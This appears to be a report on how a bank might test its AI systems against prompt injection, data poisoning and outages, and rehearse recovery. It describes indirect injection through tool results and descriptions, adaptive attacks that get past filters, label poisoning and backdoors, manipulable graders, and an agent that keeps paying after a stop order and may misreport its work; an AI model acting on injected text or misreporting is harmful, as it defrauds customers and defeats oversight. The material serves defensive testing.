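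The testers judge what the assistant did as well as what it said, because it might apologise and refuse after sending a payment, or promise a transfer it never makes. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses two measures of attack success. The strict one counts an attack only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, and the relaxed one also counts incomplete attempts. Aldermoor would want to know about a payment to a mistyped account number, even though the strict measure wouldn't count it.

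Finally, testers check that ordinary tasks still succeed, because an assistant can avoid payment fraud simply by never paying anyone. *Render Before Reading* found a mild version of this problem in Claude Haiku 4.5. No attacks succeeded under the model's default instructions, but it had often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could test it properly. Testers should also measure how often ordinary tasks succeed during an attack. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that the task and the attack can both succeed, since an agent may pay both the customer's bill and the attacker.

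### BaFin's employee assistant

BaFin's guidance on AI ends with a case study of a financial firm that wants an assistant to help staff write texts, emails and presentations. The assistant handles confidential data but makes no decisions about customers. BaFin presents all the measures as examples, not requirements.

The firm can host the assistant in three ways. It can run the model on its own hardware, which gives it full control but requires skilled staff, constant updates and enough computing capacity. It can run the model in its own closed area of a cloud, called a tenant, which keeps data inside that area but may leave the firm heavily dependent on the model's supplier. Or it can send requests to a model outside its tenant, where the main risk is that confidential data reach the supplier. For this last arrangement, BaFin suggests limiting uploads for some users, filtering out confidential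 inputs and approving the assistant only for less sensitive data. A tester could check the filter by submitting invented customer records and counting how many get through.

Many risks are the same wherever the model runs. BaFin follows them through the assistant's life:

| Stage | Example of a risk | Examples of checks and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | The assistant processes data not cleared for it | Classify data and limit access by role |
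| Developing or adapting the model | Someone corrupts training data, reference documents or the model itself | Validate data, inspect code for backdoors, run penetration tests and red teams |
| Connecting it to other systems | Attackers reach internal systems or steal model information | Isolate the assistant and review its connections |
| Daily use | Prompt injection or a fault exposes confidential information | Study which prompts cause which effects and watch for unusual activity |
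| Maintenance | Old or badly configured software leaves security gaps | Install updates, arrange external audits and simulate attacks |
| Retirement | Old data or models leak | Delete data securely and close accounts |

Three of these measures are tests in the usual sense, and they find different problems. A penetration test of the assistant's environment might reveal that its software account can open payroll files. A red team, a group of security experts who try to manipulate the model, might get it to summarise a file the user is not allowed to see. BaFin also suggests simulating cyber-attacks to measure the firm's response time. For example, if Aldermoor's testers planted an instruction at 9:00 and staff disconnected the assistant at 10:05, after a first alert at 9:40, a real attacker would have had 65 minutes to act.

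BaFin recommends separate test procedures for each use of generative AI and says that firms should test bought-in AI to the same standards as their own. This is hard when the model runs outside the firm's tenant, because the firm can examine only the model's inputs and outputs.

### The banking tasks in AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, puts an agent in a simulated bank, workplace, travel agency or chat service. Its banking part pairs each of 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, with each of nine attacker goals, for 144 cases. Software checks the agent's actions and the state of the simulated bank to determine whether an attack succeeded.

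*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models, with the same hostile text placed either in a tool's result or in the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. In the banking cases, GPT-5.4 never carried out the attack when the text was in a result, but did so 18.1% of the time when it was in a description. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 5.6% and 77.8%. The older GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 57.8% for results and 8.9% for descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 43 changed order depending on where the text was, so a bank that tested only one place could easily choose the wrong model.

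How much the descriptions matter depends on who writes them. If Aldermoor writes them all, an outsider would have to break into its systems to change them. If it connects the assistant to another company's currency converter, that company, or anyone who hacks it, could change what the model reads.

Sakib and colleagues also tested three defences on the banking tasks, using three models:

| Defence | Attack success through results | Attack success through descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
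|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark outside text as data | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Hide some tools from the model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Hiding tools stopped every attack, but the agents then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a more selective control, a gateway outside the model that blocks payments to payees not on an approved list. The gateway cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Since one payment accounted for 20 percentage points, the test probably had only about five distinct ordinary tasks, so a bank would need to measure how often the gateway blocks its own customers' legitimate payments.

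The two 2026 models in that study resisted all 20 attacks even without the gateway. But with only 20 cases, a true attack success rate of up to 14% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence, assuming the cases were a random sample. With the gateway on, the models made seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked them.

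AgentDojo's standard attack uses fixed wording, but a real attacker can rewrite an instruction that fails. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with a second language model, which is told how often earlier versions worked and writes a new one, repeating this six times. On AgentDojo tasks that included banking, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. A good score against well-known attacks may therefore mean only that the filter recognises their wording.

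Vague requests made attacks easier. When users left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, 54.2% of the rewritten attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 17.3% when users specified the action and its details. PIGuard looks for text that resembles an instruction, but a to-do list is supposed to contain instructions. Aldermoor's tests should therefore include requests such as "deal with the letters I've uploaded" as well as fully specified payments.

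Defences that limit what the agent may do resisted attacks better. Three of them kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request on the two models for which Ma and colleagues give this breakdown. One of the three, DRIFT, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's success on ordinary tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%, while the other two reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Most of these models are well behind the best available in December 2026, so the results are better evidence about how to test than about how often a new model would fail.

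### Agents in financial jobs

AgentDojo tests simple requests from a bank customer, while *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the work of financial staff, such as approving loans, reviewing insurance claims and looking for money laundering. Its 31 scenarios are based on real regulatory cases, and each has a database that the agent can change. The scenarios contain 107 weaknesses, such as a way to get a loan approved without the required checks. The researchers wrote attacks on each weakness using eight techniques, for a total of 856 attack cases, and added 107 legitimate requests.

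Average attack success ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. The ranking changes if the tester counts the weaknesses that at least one technique could exploit. Haiku had 28 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 22, although Sonnet's average was slightly higher, at 7.4%. The count is more useful to a bank because an attacker who can try all eight techniques needs only one to work.

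Yang and colleagues conclude that persuasion works better than technical tricks. This holds for Qwen3-Max, where 64.5% of attacks that assigned the model a role succeeded, compared with 41.1% of those that disguised the request with an encoding. For Haiku, the order was reversed, at 5.6% and 8.4%, but the difference is only three cases out of 107. The claim that credit work is safer than insurance work is also doubtful, because the paper's list of credit scenarios includes reviewing insurance claims and analysing suspicious transactions, and its percentages for credit match the number of cases on that mixed list.

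The study also tested guard models, which screen requests for attacks. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 61.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 37.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 43.9% of legitimate requests. If Aldermoor's assistant handled 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them attacks, Llama Guard 4 would catch about six of the attacks and wrongly flag nearly 3,000 legitimate requests at the study's rates.

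FinVault counts every successful attack equally, whether it exposes one address or approves a fraudulent loan. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) takes severity into account. A bank could do this simply by recording how much money or how many customer records were at risk in each case.

### When a second model scores the answers

Software can check whether a payment left an account, but it cannot easily detect whether a reply gave dangerous advice or revealed too much about a customer. Having people read thousands of replies is expensive, so testers often use a second language model to grade them, although it also makes mistakes.

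*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human judgments on 6,642 replies from models under attack, all of which one automated grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper gives this share as 78%, which contradicts its own counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. The sample leaves out the obvious refusals that the first grader had marked harmless, so graders would score better on a complete set of replies, though testers rely on graders most for the doubtful ones.

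False alarms become more of a problem as the tester repeats each case. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a case run 60 times has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once, even if the assistant never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack that generates many replies and keeps the one that looks most harmful to a grader. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

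The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. If a grader flags 80 of Aldermoor's 1,000 test conversations and staff confirm 40, the success rate falls from 8% to 4%. But the grader may have missed some failures, so staff should read a random sample of the other 920 conversations. If they find four failures in 200, there are probably about 18 among the 920, and the best estimate of the success rate rises to 5.8%.

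Simple agreement between the grader and staff can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose staff find 10 failures in 200 conversations, and the grader also flags 10 but only three are the same. They agree on 93% of the conversations, although the grader missed seven failures out of 10. Cohen's kappa, which *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) lists among the main measures for checking graders, allows for agreement by chance:

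kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both label 5% of conversations as failures, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.26, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

Using several graders doesn't solve the problem, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which nearly all of them agreed and were usually wrong. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers could manipulate graders, and that how easily depended heavily on the grader's instructions and underlying model. A later review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), puts the effect of the instructions alone at up to 40 percentage points. Aldermoor should settle on the grader's model and instructions before a test, and recheck the grader against staff labels if either changes. The grader also reads the hostile text, and may follow instructions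 in it.

### What the bank can test and what only the provider can

Aldermoor can test everything it has built around the rented model, including the instructions, documents, tools and access rights. It can also attack the complete assistant from outside, as a customer would. It cannot calculate gradients to search for attacks because it lacks the weights, and it cannot inspect the training data for poisoning or backdoors. These limits matter because earlier researchers with full access and ample computing power achieved attack success rates above 90% against many published defences, as Ma and colleagues report. A bank that runs an open-weight model can do the gradient tests itself, though it may still know little about the training data.

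For the rest, the bank has to rely on what providers publish. Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 are encouraging. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan did not test Aldermoor's tools or documents, so the bank's rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

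OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison can help a bank choose between the two models, but not estimate how many attacks would succeed. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only Anthropic published attack success rates for up to 200 attempts, and results with safeguards on and off. Independent tests can fill some of these gaps. The testing firm Promptfoo tried to get GPT-5.2 to break its safety rules, and the attacks' success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the firm used conversations with several turns.

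Providers' tests share some of the weaknesses of the research. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested prompt injection with known attacks, which may overstate resistance to new ones. In a separate safety test, it traced some errors to the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to prompt-injection tests. A bank should ask its provider which version it tested, how many attempts it allowed, whether the attacks adapted to the defences and how it checked the grader.

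OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show why good provider scores don't replace the bank's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the model resisted direct injection well but failed more often when the hostile text came through tools and outside content. The article advises companies to check every tool call against the user's own permissions and to require human approval for payments. Aldermoor can test those controls without the model. A tester logs in as one customer, sends the payment software a request to move another customer's money, and checks that the software refuses. If the software refuses, an injected instruction to make the same transfer should fail too, however the attacker words it.

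## How is the recovery of an AI model rehearsed, and what have exercises shown?

If an attack or fault gets past every control, a bank must keep serving customers without the model and then restore a version it can trust. Staff can rehearse this by talking through the failure, simulating it on copies of the bank's systems, or switching a live service to its fallback. EU law requires yearly tests but leaves banks much freedom in choosing the exercise.

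### Discussion, simulation and a real switch

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, the people who would manage a failure meet, and an organiser describes events and asks what they would do. Aldermoor's organiser might announce that it is 2 a.m. on a Saturday and the fraud model is holding regular customers' payments. The head of fraud assumes the on-call engineer can turn the model off, but the engineer assumes only the head of fraud can authorise it. A discussion can reveal that misunderstanding in an hour at little cost, but it cannot show how long the switch takes or whether the backup will load.

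In a simulation, staff run a copy of the system on past payments, the organiser corrupts one of its inputs, and the staff respond with their usual alarms and tools. This shows how long their response takes. It may also reveal that an archived model no longer runs because the software around it has changed. But a simulation leaves out the customer complaints and the thousands of extra payments that investigators would have to deal with in a real incident.

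A real switch sends actual payments through the fallback. It is the only one of these exercises that shows whether the fallback works with real customers and staff, and it does so only for the volume and hours tested. A bank can limit the harm by switching a small share of payments, but it then has to scale down the staff in proportion. If Aldermoor puts 5% of payments through its fallback rules, a fair test would allow only 5% of the investigators' time for the results, because the full team would cope easily.

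Exercises also differ in length. *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026), the Danish central bank's report on an exercise for the country's financial sector, compares two formats. A standard crisis exercise lasts about a day and tests immediate reactions under pressure. A slower one gives firms time to try an approach, test it with others and reconsider it. The slower format suits corrupted data and silent degradation, which can take weeks to understand. However, it needs far more resources and is hard to repeat often.

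### From the first fault to the last corrected decision

Suppose a fifth of Aldermoor's 2,000 daily loan applications come through a price-comparison website. After a software update, the website starts sending the loan model household income instead of the applicant's own. Nothing crashes, but the model gives these applicants better scores than they deserve.

This is a severe but plausible scenario, and the organiser has to write down exactly what goes wrong, when it starts, what staff can see and what else is unavailable. The last is easy to forget. Danmarks Nationalbank notes that most contingency plans assume the rest of the sector is operating normally, and it asks firms whether they have documented such assumptions. Aldermoor's organiser could make the exercise harder by making the credit bureau unavailable too.

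The bank should set its pass marks before the exercise, or it may be tempted to accept whatever times staff achieve. Aldermoor might require staff to detect the fault within two working days, stop the affected approvals within an hour of detecting it, restore normal scoring within one more working day, and list every affected application within a week.

The organiser then injects the fault into a copy of the system without telling the people who monitor it. An exercise that begins by announcing "the loan model has failed" skips detection, which is the hardest part of dealing with silent degradation. In this case, the approval rate for the website's applicants rises from 60% to 75%, but the rate for all applicants rises by only three percentage points. An alarm triggered when the overall rate moves by more than five points would not go off, but one that applied the same limit to each source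 of applications would.

Someone must then decide whether to suspend automatic approvals before the cause is clear. The organiser should time this decision separately from the technical work, because if engineers need ten minutes and managers take five hours, better software will barely shorten the recovery.

To contain the fault, staff stop automatic approvals from the website, pause any retraining and preserve the logs. Loan officers can then review the affected applications by hand. They can assess 300 a day, so the website's 400 would slowly build a queue, while all 2,000 would overwhelm them. The fallback is therefore much more workable when staff know which applications are affected.

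Staff who respond by restoring last month's model will get the same bad approvals, because the model was never broken. They have to correct the income feed. Before reconnecting it, they should run past applications through the whole system, from the feed to the final decision, and compare the results with the correct decisions. They can then return the website's applications to automatic scoring in stages.

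The last step is to correct past decisions. If the fault lasted ten working days, it affected 4,000 applications, and the 15-point rise in approvals led to about 600 loans that the bank would otherwise have refused. Aldermoor cannot undo loans it has already paid out, but it can set money aside for losses and contact borrowers who may struggle to repay. If a fault had caused wrongful refusals instead, the bank could invite those applicants to apply again. In both cases, it needs a record of the inputs and model version behind every decision. An exercise that ends when the model is restored would not show whether the bank has these records.

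### Poisoned training labels

After a poisoning attack, the newest backup may be as corrupt as the live model, so the bank restores the last version it can show to be clean. The exercise tests whether staff can find that version.

In Aldermoor's exercise, the organiser copies the training data and adds false labels to the copy, dated from 10 March onwards. The labels come from a fictional ring of account holders who confirm their own fraudulent transactions as genuine. The fraud model retrained in May has learned from these labels. In June, staff receive one suspicious account as a clue. They trace the ring, find its earliest false label and choose the February model, the newest one trained entirely on data from before that label.

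If a second search then finds a false label from early January, the February model is also suspect, and the recovery point moves back to November. The first false label that staff find shows only that the poisoning had begun by that label's date. A good exercise therefore includes an earlier false label that a quick search will miss, to test whether staff stop looking too soon.

An old model can score well on tests and still contain a backdoor. Staff therefore also need the archived training data, a record of which data each version used, and a digital fingerprint of the model file, which would change if anyone altered the file. If Aldermoor kept the February model but deleted its training data, it could show that nobody had altered the file since February, but not that the training labels were correct.

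Going back to the February model would let more fraud through, because it was not trained on the newest kinds. Suppose 1,000 of the payments Aldermoor receives each day are fraudulent. The May model catches 800 of them and the February model catches 720. At €190 for each missed fraud, the older model costs an extra €15,200 a day. If the ring is stealing €40,000 a day by exploiting the May model, going back is still cheaper. Staff could instead delete the suspect labels and retrain, but this takes time and works only if they have found nearly all of them. The exercise should make staff choose between going back and retraining with incomplete evidence, as they would have to in June.

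The Danish exercise is a close parallel, although it involved no AI model. Denmark's financial supervisor and central bank ran it in 2025 with 11 organisations, including large banks, data-processing companies and the securities depository. In the scenario, attackers gradually altered securities-trading data for weeks before anyone noticed, so the backups might have been corrupted too. The organisers prepared data sets that simulated the corruption. Participants worked through written exercises, managed parts of the crisis in real time and held a workshop on restoring the market.

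According to Danmarks Nationalbank, no participant in the Danish exercise could reconstruct the correct data alone, because each firm held only part of it. The firms had to agree on how to check and compare their records, and to balance reopening quickly against making sure that the data were reliable. The exercise led to a project to write a joint playbook for a breakdown in securities trading. A bank with a poisoned fraud model may face a similar problem, since other banks' records of the same accounts could help it work out when the first false label appeared. The participants did not have to retrain a model or judge whether an old one was safe, so the exercise does not show how long either task would take.

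### A fraud model that blocks genuine payments

Aldermoor screens 2,000,000 payments a day and normally holds 0.5% of them, or 10,000. In the next exercise, the organiser breaks the field that records whether a card has paid a shop before, so that it always reads "no". Regular customers now appear to be new, and the model holds 8% of payments. It still answers every request on time, and no server alarm goes off. An alarm on the share of payments held would go off within the first hour, when the model holds about 6,700 payments instead of the usual 400.

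A real wave of fraud would also raise that share, and turning the model off during one would be a costly mistake. Investigators can tell the two apart by checking a random sample of held payments. Normally, 800 of the 10,000 held payments are fraudulent, so a sample of 200 should contain about 16 frauds. With the broken field, the model holds 160,000 payments a day for roughly the same 800 frauds, so the sample should contain about one. During a real wave, the number would probably stay near 16 or rise.

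Suppose staff take an hour to detect the fault and decide what to do, and another two hours to switch to fixed rules. Aldermoor's UK impact tolerance allows more than 5% of card payments to fail for up to four hours, so the bank passes with an hour to spare. Its 30-minute recovery objective doesn't apply because it covers outages, and the model kept running throughout.

By the time the rules take over, the model has held about 20,000 payments, of which perhaps 100 are fraudulent. Staff have to release the rest and refund any fees the delay caused. They must also keep the records from those three hours out of the next training set, or correct the broken field in them first.

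A bank can also reduce the harm while payments are stuck, for example by giving affected customers credit. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* lists this as a main finding of its 2022 test, in which firms modelled the effects of corrupted data in a retail payments scheme. The test was a desktop exercise designed to explore the problem rather than to pass or fail firms. It tested the response to unreliable payment data, but not the recovery of a fraud model.

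### A fallback that passes on the first day

The two-hour switch met the tolerance, but the fixed rules are cruder than the model. They flag 1.5% of payments, or 30,000 a day, and Aldermoor's investigators can clear only 12,000, so the backlog grows by 18,000 a day. This doesn't breach the bank's tolerance, because the rules hold far less than 5% of each day's payments.

When the model returns to service, it flags 10,000 payments a day, which leaves investigators time to clear 2,000 a day from the backlog. They therefore need nine days to clear the backlog from each day on the rules.

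| Days on the fallback rules | Payments waiting | Wait for a newly held payment | Time to clear the backlog after the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 1.5 days | 9 days |
| 3 | 54,000 | 4.5 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 90,000 | 7.5 days | 45 days |
| 14 | 252,000 | 21 days | 126 days |

A short live test would miss the problem. If Aldermoor ran the rules for two hours and then switched back, the rules would flag about 2,500 payments. Investigators working at an even pace around the clock would clear 1,000 of them in those two hours and the other 1,500 within the next day, so everyone would probably conclude that the fallback worked.

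The bank could discover the shortfall without affecting live payments by running a recent day's payments through a copy of the rules and counting the flags. With the present staff, the queue will stay level only if the rules flag no more than 0.6% of payments. Otherwise, Aldermoor would need two and a half times as many investigators. The next exercise should have a pass mark for the queue as well as for the switch, such as no held payment waiting longer than 24 hours.

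Aldermoor could also investigate the 12,000 most suspicious payments each day and release the other 18,000. If 1% of those released are fraudulent, the bank loses 180 × €190, or €34,200 a day. Holding them instead would delay 17,820 honest customers at a cost of €10 each, or €178,200, and probably more if they had to wait a week. Releasing them is cheaper as long as fewer than 5% are fraudulent. That share could rise if criminals noticed which payments the bank no longer checked, so staff should keep investigating a random sample of the released payments.

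### Losing an outside model provider

In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut European users off from one advanced model for weeks and left another restricted. Banks using those models had no fault to repair. Although this was a real disruption rather than an exercise, no published measurements show how well banks' fallbacks performed.

Suppliers can also cause disruption by accident. The Bank of England points to the worldwide IT outage in July 2024, which began with a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike. An exercise should specify how long the supplier will be unavailable, because a six-week outage may need a quite different fallback from one that lasts an afternoon.

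Aldermoor's organiser cuts the connection between a copy of the assistant and its model, and tells staff that it will stay cut for six weeks. Staff may first be surprised by how many other things stop. Shelby gives the example of a firm that uses one provider for its customer assistant, several internal tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. Each use may look non-critical on its own, but losing them all at once could be serious. Staff can find some of the programs that depend on the provider by blocking it on a test network and seeing which ones fail. They won't find bought-in software that contacts the provider from the vendor's own servers, so they also have to ask vendors.

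Staff then connect a substitute model and rerun the assistant's saved tests. The substitute might answer most questions well but fail to block cards because it formats its requests to the card system differently. Aldermoor could restore question-answering first and send stolen-card reports to the phone line. The bank should also repeat the prompt-injection tests, since models differ greatly in how well they resist hostile text. Shelby recommends placing a software layer between the bank's applications and the model, so that staff can replace the provider in one place. The exercise shows how much work remains even with such a layer. It also shows whether the substitute depends on the same cloud company as the original model or is subject to the same government's orders.

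If no substitute is ready, customers will phone. Suppose half of the assistant's 10,000 daily requests turn into six-minute calls. That is 500 hours of calls a day, and if each adviser can spend six hours a day on the phone, Aldermoor would need 84 more advisers. The figure of half is a guess, which the bank could improve by turning the assistant off for a small group of customers for a day and counting how many call.

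### Stopping an agent

A banking agent that goes wrong can make many mistakes in a few minutes, and it continues until somebody stops it. Suppose Aldermoor runs a simulation with invented customers in which its assistant reads a hostile instruction in a batch of payment references. At 9:50 the assistant starts sending 40 payments a minute to the wrong accounts. An alarm goes off at 10:00, and a manager orders a stop at 10:12. An engineer closes the chat service immediately, but the agent keeps working through queued tasks and makes its last payment at 10:20. By then it has sent 1,200 false payments, 320 of them after the order to stop.

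The number of actions the agent takes after the order to stop is a good measure of whether it passes, and here it should be close to zero. Closing the chat service only prevented new requests. To stop the payments, staff had to cancel the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it use the payment system. Staff should do this outside the model, because a model that is following an attacker's instructions may ignore a request to stop.

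Shelby argues that AI components should have short-lived credentials with limited permissions, and restricted outside connections, so that errors stay within set boundaries. If Aldermoor's agent had to renew its credentials every five minutes and the bank blocked further renewals at 10:12, the agent could make at most 200 more payments. With hourly renewal, it could make up to 2,400. Cancelling the credentials immediately would be better still, but a short lifetime limits the damage if cancellation fails.

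After the stop, staff have to find out what the agent did. They should rely on the payment system's records, since the agent's account of its work may be incomplete or false. Some tasks will be half finished. For example, the agent may have blocked a card without ordering a replacement. Staff must also remove the hostile text before restarting the agent, or it may read the same instruction again. If they simply rerun the queue, the agent could repeat payments that have already gone through.

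The fallback needs testing too, because stopping the agent also stops it from helping honest customers. If customers rely on the agent to report stolen cards, the phone line has to take over within minutes.

### Deciding which fallbacks to rehearse

A bank with dozens of AI systems cannot run every scenario on each one. In July 2026, Shelby proposed a way to set priorities. The bank first links each AI system to the services that depend on it. It then judges how critical the system is and how easily those services could continue without it. A system is substitutable if the bank could adopt another model or provider in an acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form, such as manual review, within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists.

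| Tier | AI system | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | Highly critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without the AI and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and check that critical services don't come to depend on it |
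| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby also wants impact tolerances to cover correctness as well as downtime, so that a model that becomes too inaccurate triggers the fallback, as an outage would. One proposed check uses canary records, cases with known answers that the bank regularly sends through the model. Aldermoor could score 500 past loan applications every night and raise an alarm if more than ten decisions changed. This would catch a provider's unannounced update or a broken calculation, but not a change in the bank's customers, because the 500 applications stay the same.

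The proposal's strictest demand is that a documented fallback counts as a control only if the bank has the staff and skills to use it and exercises it often enough to keep it working. If the manual process has lapsed, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the system as irreducible. In one of the paper's examples, a customer assistant backed by a contact centre belongs in Tier 2, but moves towards Tier 1 if the firm cuts the contact centre below the size the fallback requires.

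Aldermoor's fraud model shows why a tier should have a time limit. The bank can fall back on fixed rules, so the model belongs in Tier 2 for an outage of a few hours. After five days, however, a newly held payment waits more than a week, and the service has arguably failed. Aldermoor should record how long the fallback has worked at full volume, and treat the model as Tier 1 for longer outages until it can handle the queue.

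Shelby illustrates this conceptual framework with invented cases and reports no trial at a bank, so nobody yet knows whether different teams would sort the same systems the same way or whether firms that use it recover faster. Shelby acknowledges that the categories are qualitative and that firms will find a provider's model much harder to monitor than their own. The case for exercising fallbacks is strong even without trial data, because the backlog at Aldermoor follows from simple arithmetic that a written plan can easily omit.

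### What the published exercises tested

The largest of these exercises tested the recovery of databases. The ECB (2024) gave 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure failed and a cyberattack severely affected their core systems' databases. All of the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Supervisors asked 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery, provide evidence that it had worked and host an inspection visit. Banks had to show that they could restore backed-up data, coordinate with critical suppliers and use workarounds in the meantime.

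The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. Tuominen (2024), in *Enhancing banks’ resilience against cyber threats*, wrote that banks must be able to recover from worst-case scenarios and meet their own recovery objectives. Claims Journal reported in *Banks Need to Prioritize Spending on Cyber Defenses, ECB Says* (2024) that several lenders showed material weaknesses in their response to the simulated attack. The ECB sent detailed findings to each bank, and its public summary doesn't give the number that met their recovery objectives. The tests are strong evidence of how well banks can restore data, which they would also have to do after losing a model, but a bank could restore its databases correctly and still reload a poisoned fraud model with them.

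In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour discussion exercise about a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part at a Microsoft site in Virginia. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims included examining companies' response procedures and finding better ways to share information. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. These exercises could improve cooperation during an incident, but they did not measure how quickly a bank can restore a model or whether its fallback can handle the volume.

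Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together authorities and financial firms, maintains a library of scenarios. UK Finance, the trade body that co-chairs the group with the Bank of England, describes the library as an industry guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that the group's two AI scenarios concern attackers who use new AI technologies. These scenarios are material for exercises and contain no results. A bank that rehearses only these two will practise defending itself against AI but won't practise replacing its own AI. Aldermoor could adapt one by having the attackers corrupt its fraud labels after they break in.

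The Bank of England launched a test in April 2026 based on disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. Such a disruption could easily interrupt a rented language model. The Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, told the Treasury Committee in July that the Bank was considering whether some critical services should have a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum service while the main systems are down. For a fraud model, that minimum would have to include enough people to review everything the stand-in flags.

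| Exercise | Form | What failed | Did it test an AI model's recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, 2024 | Questionnaire for 109 banks; real recovery at 28 | Core databases | No, only the recovery of data and IT systems |
| CISA, 2024 | Four-hour discussion | An AI-enabled system | No, only the response to an AI incident |
| Denmark, 2025 | Written and real-time exercises | Securities-trading data and possibly backups | No, but its scenario resembles poisoning |
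| Bank of England, 2022 | Desktop exercise | Retail payment data | No, only the response to corrupted data |
| Bank of England, 2026 | Test under way | A cloud provider and other suppliers | No findings until summer 2027 |

Banks have also run private tests, though apparently not many. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 150 UK banking executives and found that 93% believed their bank could keep operating through a large-scale AI disruption. But 47% had carried out only one scenario test for the failure of AI-enabled systems, and 26% had carried out none. Because 93% and 26% add up to 119%, at least 19% of the executives were confident despite having run no test. The published results do not separate tests that were only discussions from tests that switched to a fallback in live operation, so even the banks that ran a test may not know how long their fallback would last.

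## How do the tests fit into one programme?

A bank that has never tested for AI failure first has to decide where to start. Aldermoor cannot attack every model each month and also rehearse the loss of each one, so it needs to list its AI systems, rank them and schedule the tests.

### The inventory and two rankings

Staff who know about the fraud model may not know that a bought-in document reader sends its pages to a language model. BaFin therefore wants firms to record training data, software libraries and hardware as well as models. It also warns that code written with an AI assistant may call AI functions the user doesn't know about. Static code analysis, which examines a program without running it, can find such calls. Agents need their own entries in the inventory. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) summarises a March seminar at which an industry speaker said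 firms may soon run large numbers of agents and will need inventories and monitoring to keep control of them.

For each system, Aldermoor records the service it supports, its owner, its maker, where data from outsiders enters, and how long the fallback lasts. It then ranks the systems twice, because a single ranking by importance would waste effort. For example, nobody gains much by fooling the model that forecasts how much money the bank's cash machines need, but if the model fails before a holiday weekend, the machines may run empty.

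For adversarial tests, the bank asks who would profit from an error, whether they can reach the inputs, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. For recovery tests, it asks how much harm losing the system would cause and how soon the fallback would fail.

| AI system | Priority for adversarial tests | Priority for recovery tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | High: criminals try to fool it every day | High: the queue under fixed rules grows from the first day |
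| Assistant | High: it reads outsiders' text and can make payments | High: customers use it to report stolen cards |
| Loan model | Medium: applicants gain, but only small loans are automatic | Medium: officers can review 300 of 2,000 daily applications |
| Cash forecast | Low: nobody gains much | Medium: last year's figures would serve for a few days |
| Memo summariser | Low: staff read the original too | Low: staff can do without it |

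### A year's plan

Aldermoor retrains its fraud model in February, May, August and November. Suppose a full attack on the model, including a fresh search for weaknesses, takes 20 working days, and replaying the attacks that worked before takes one day. Four full attacks a year would take 80 days. Two full attacks and four replays would take 44, which frees 36 days for testing the loan model and the assistant.

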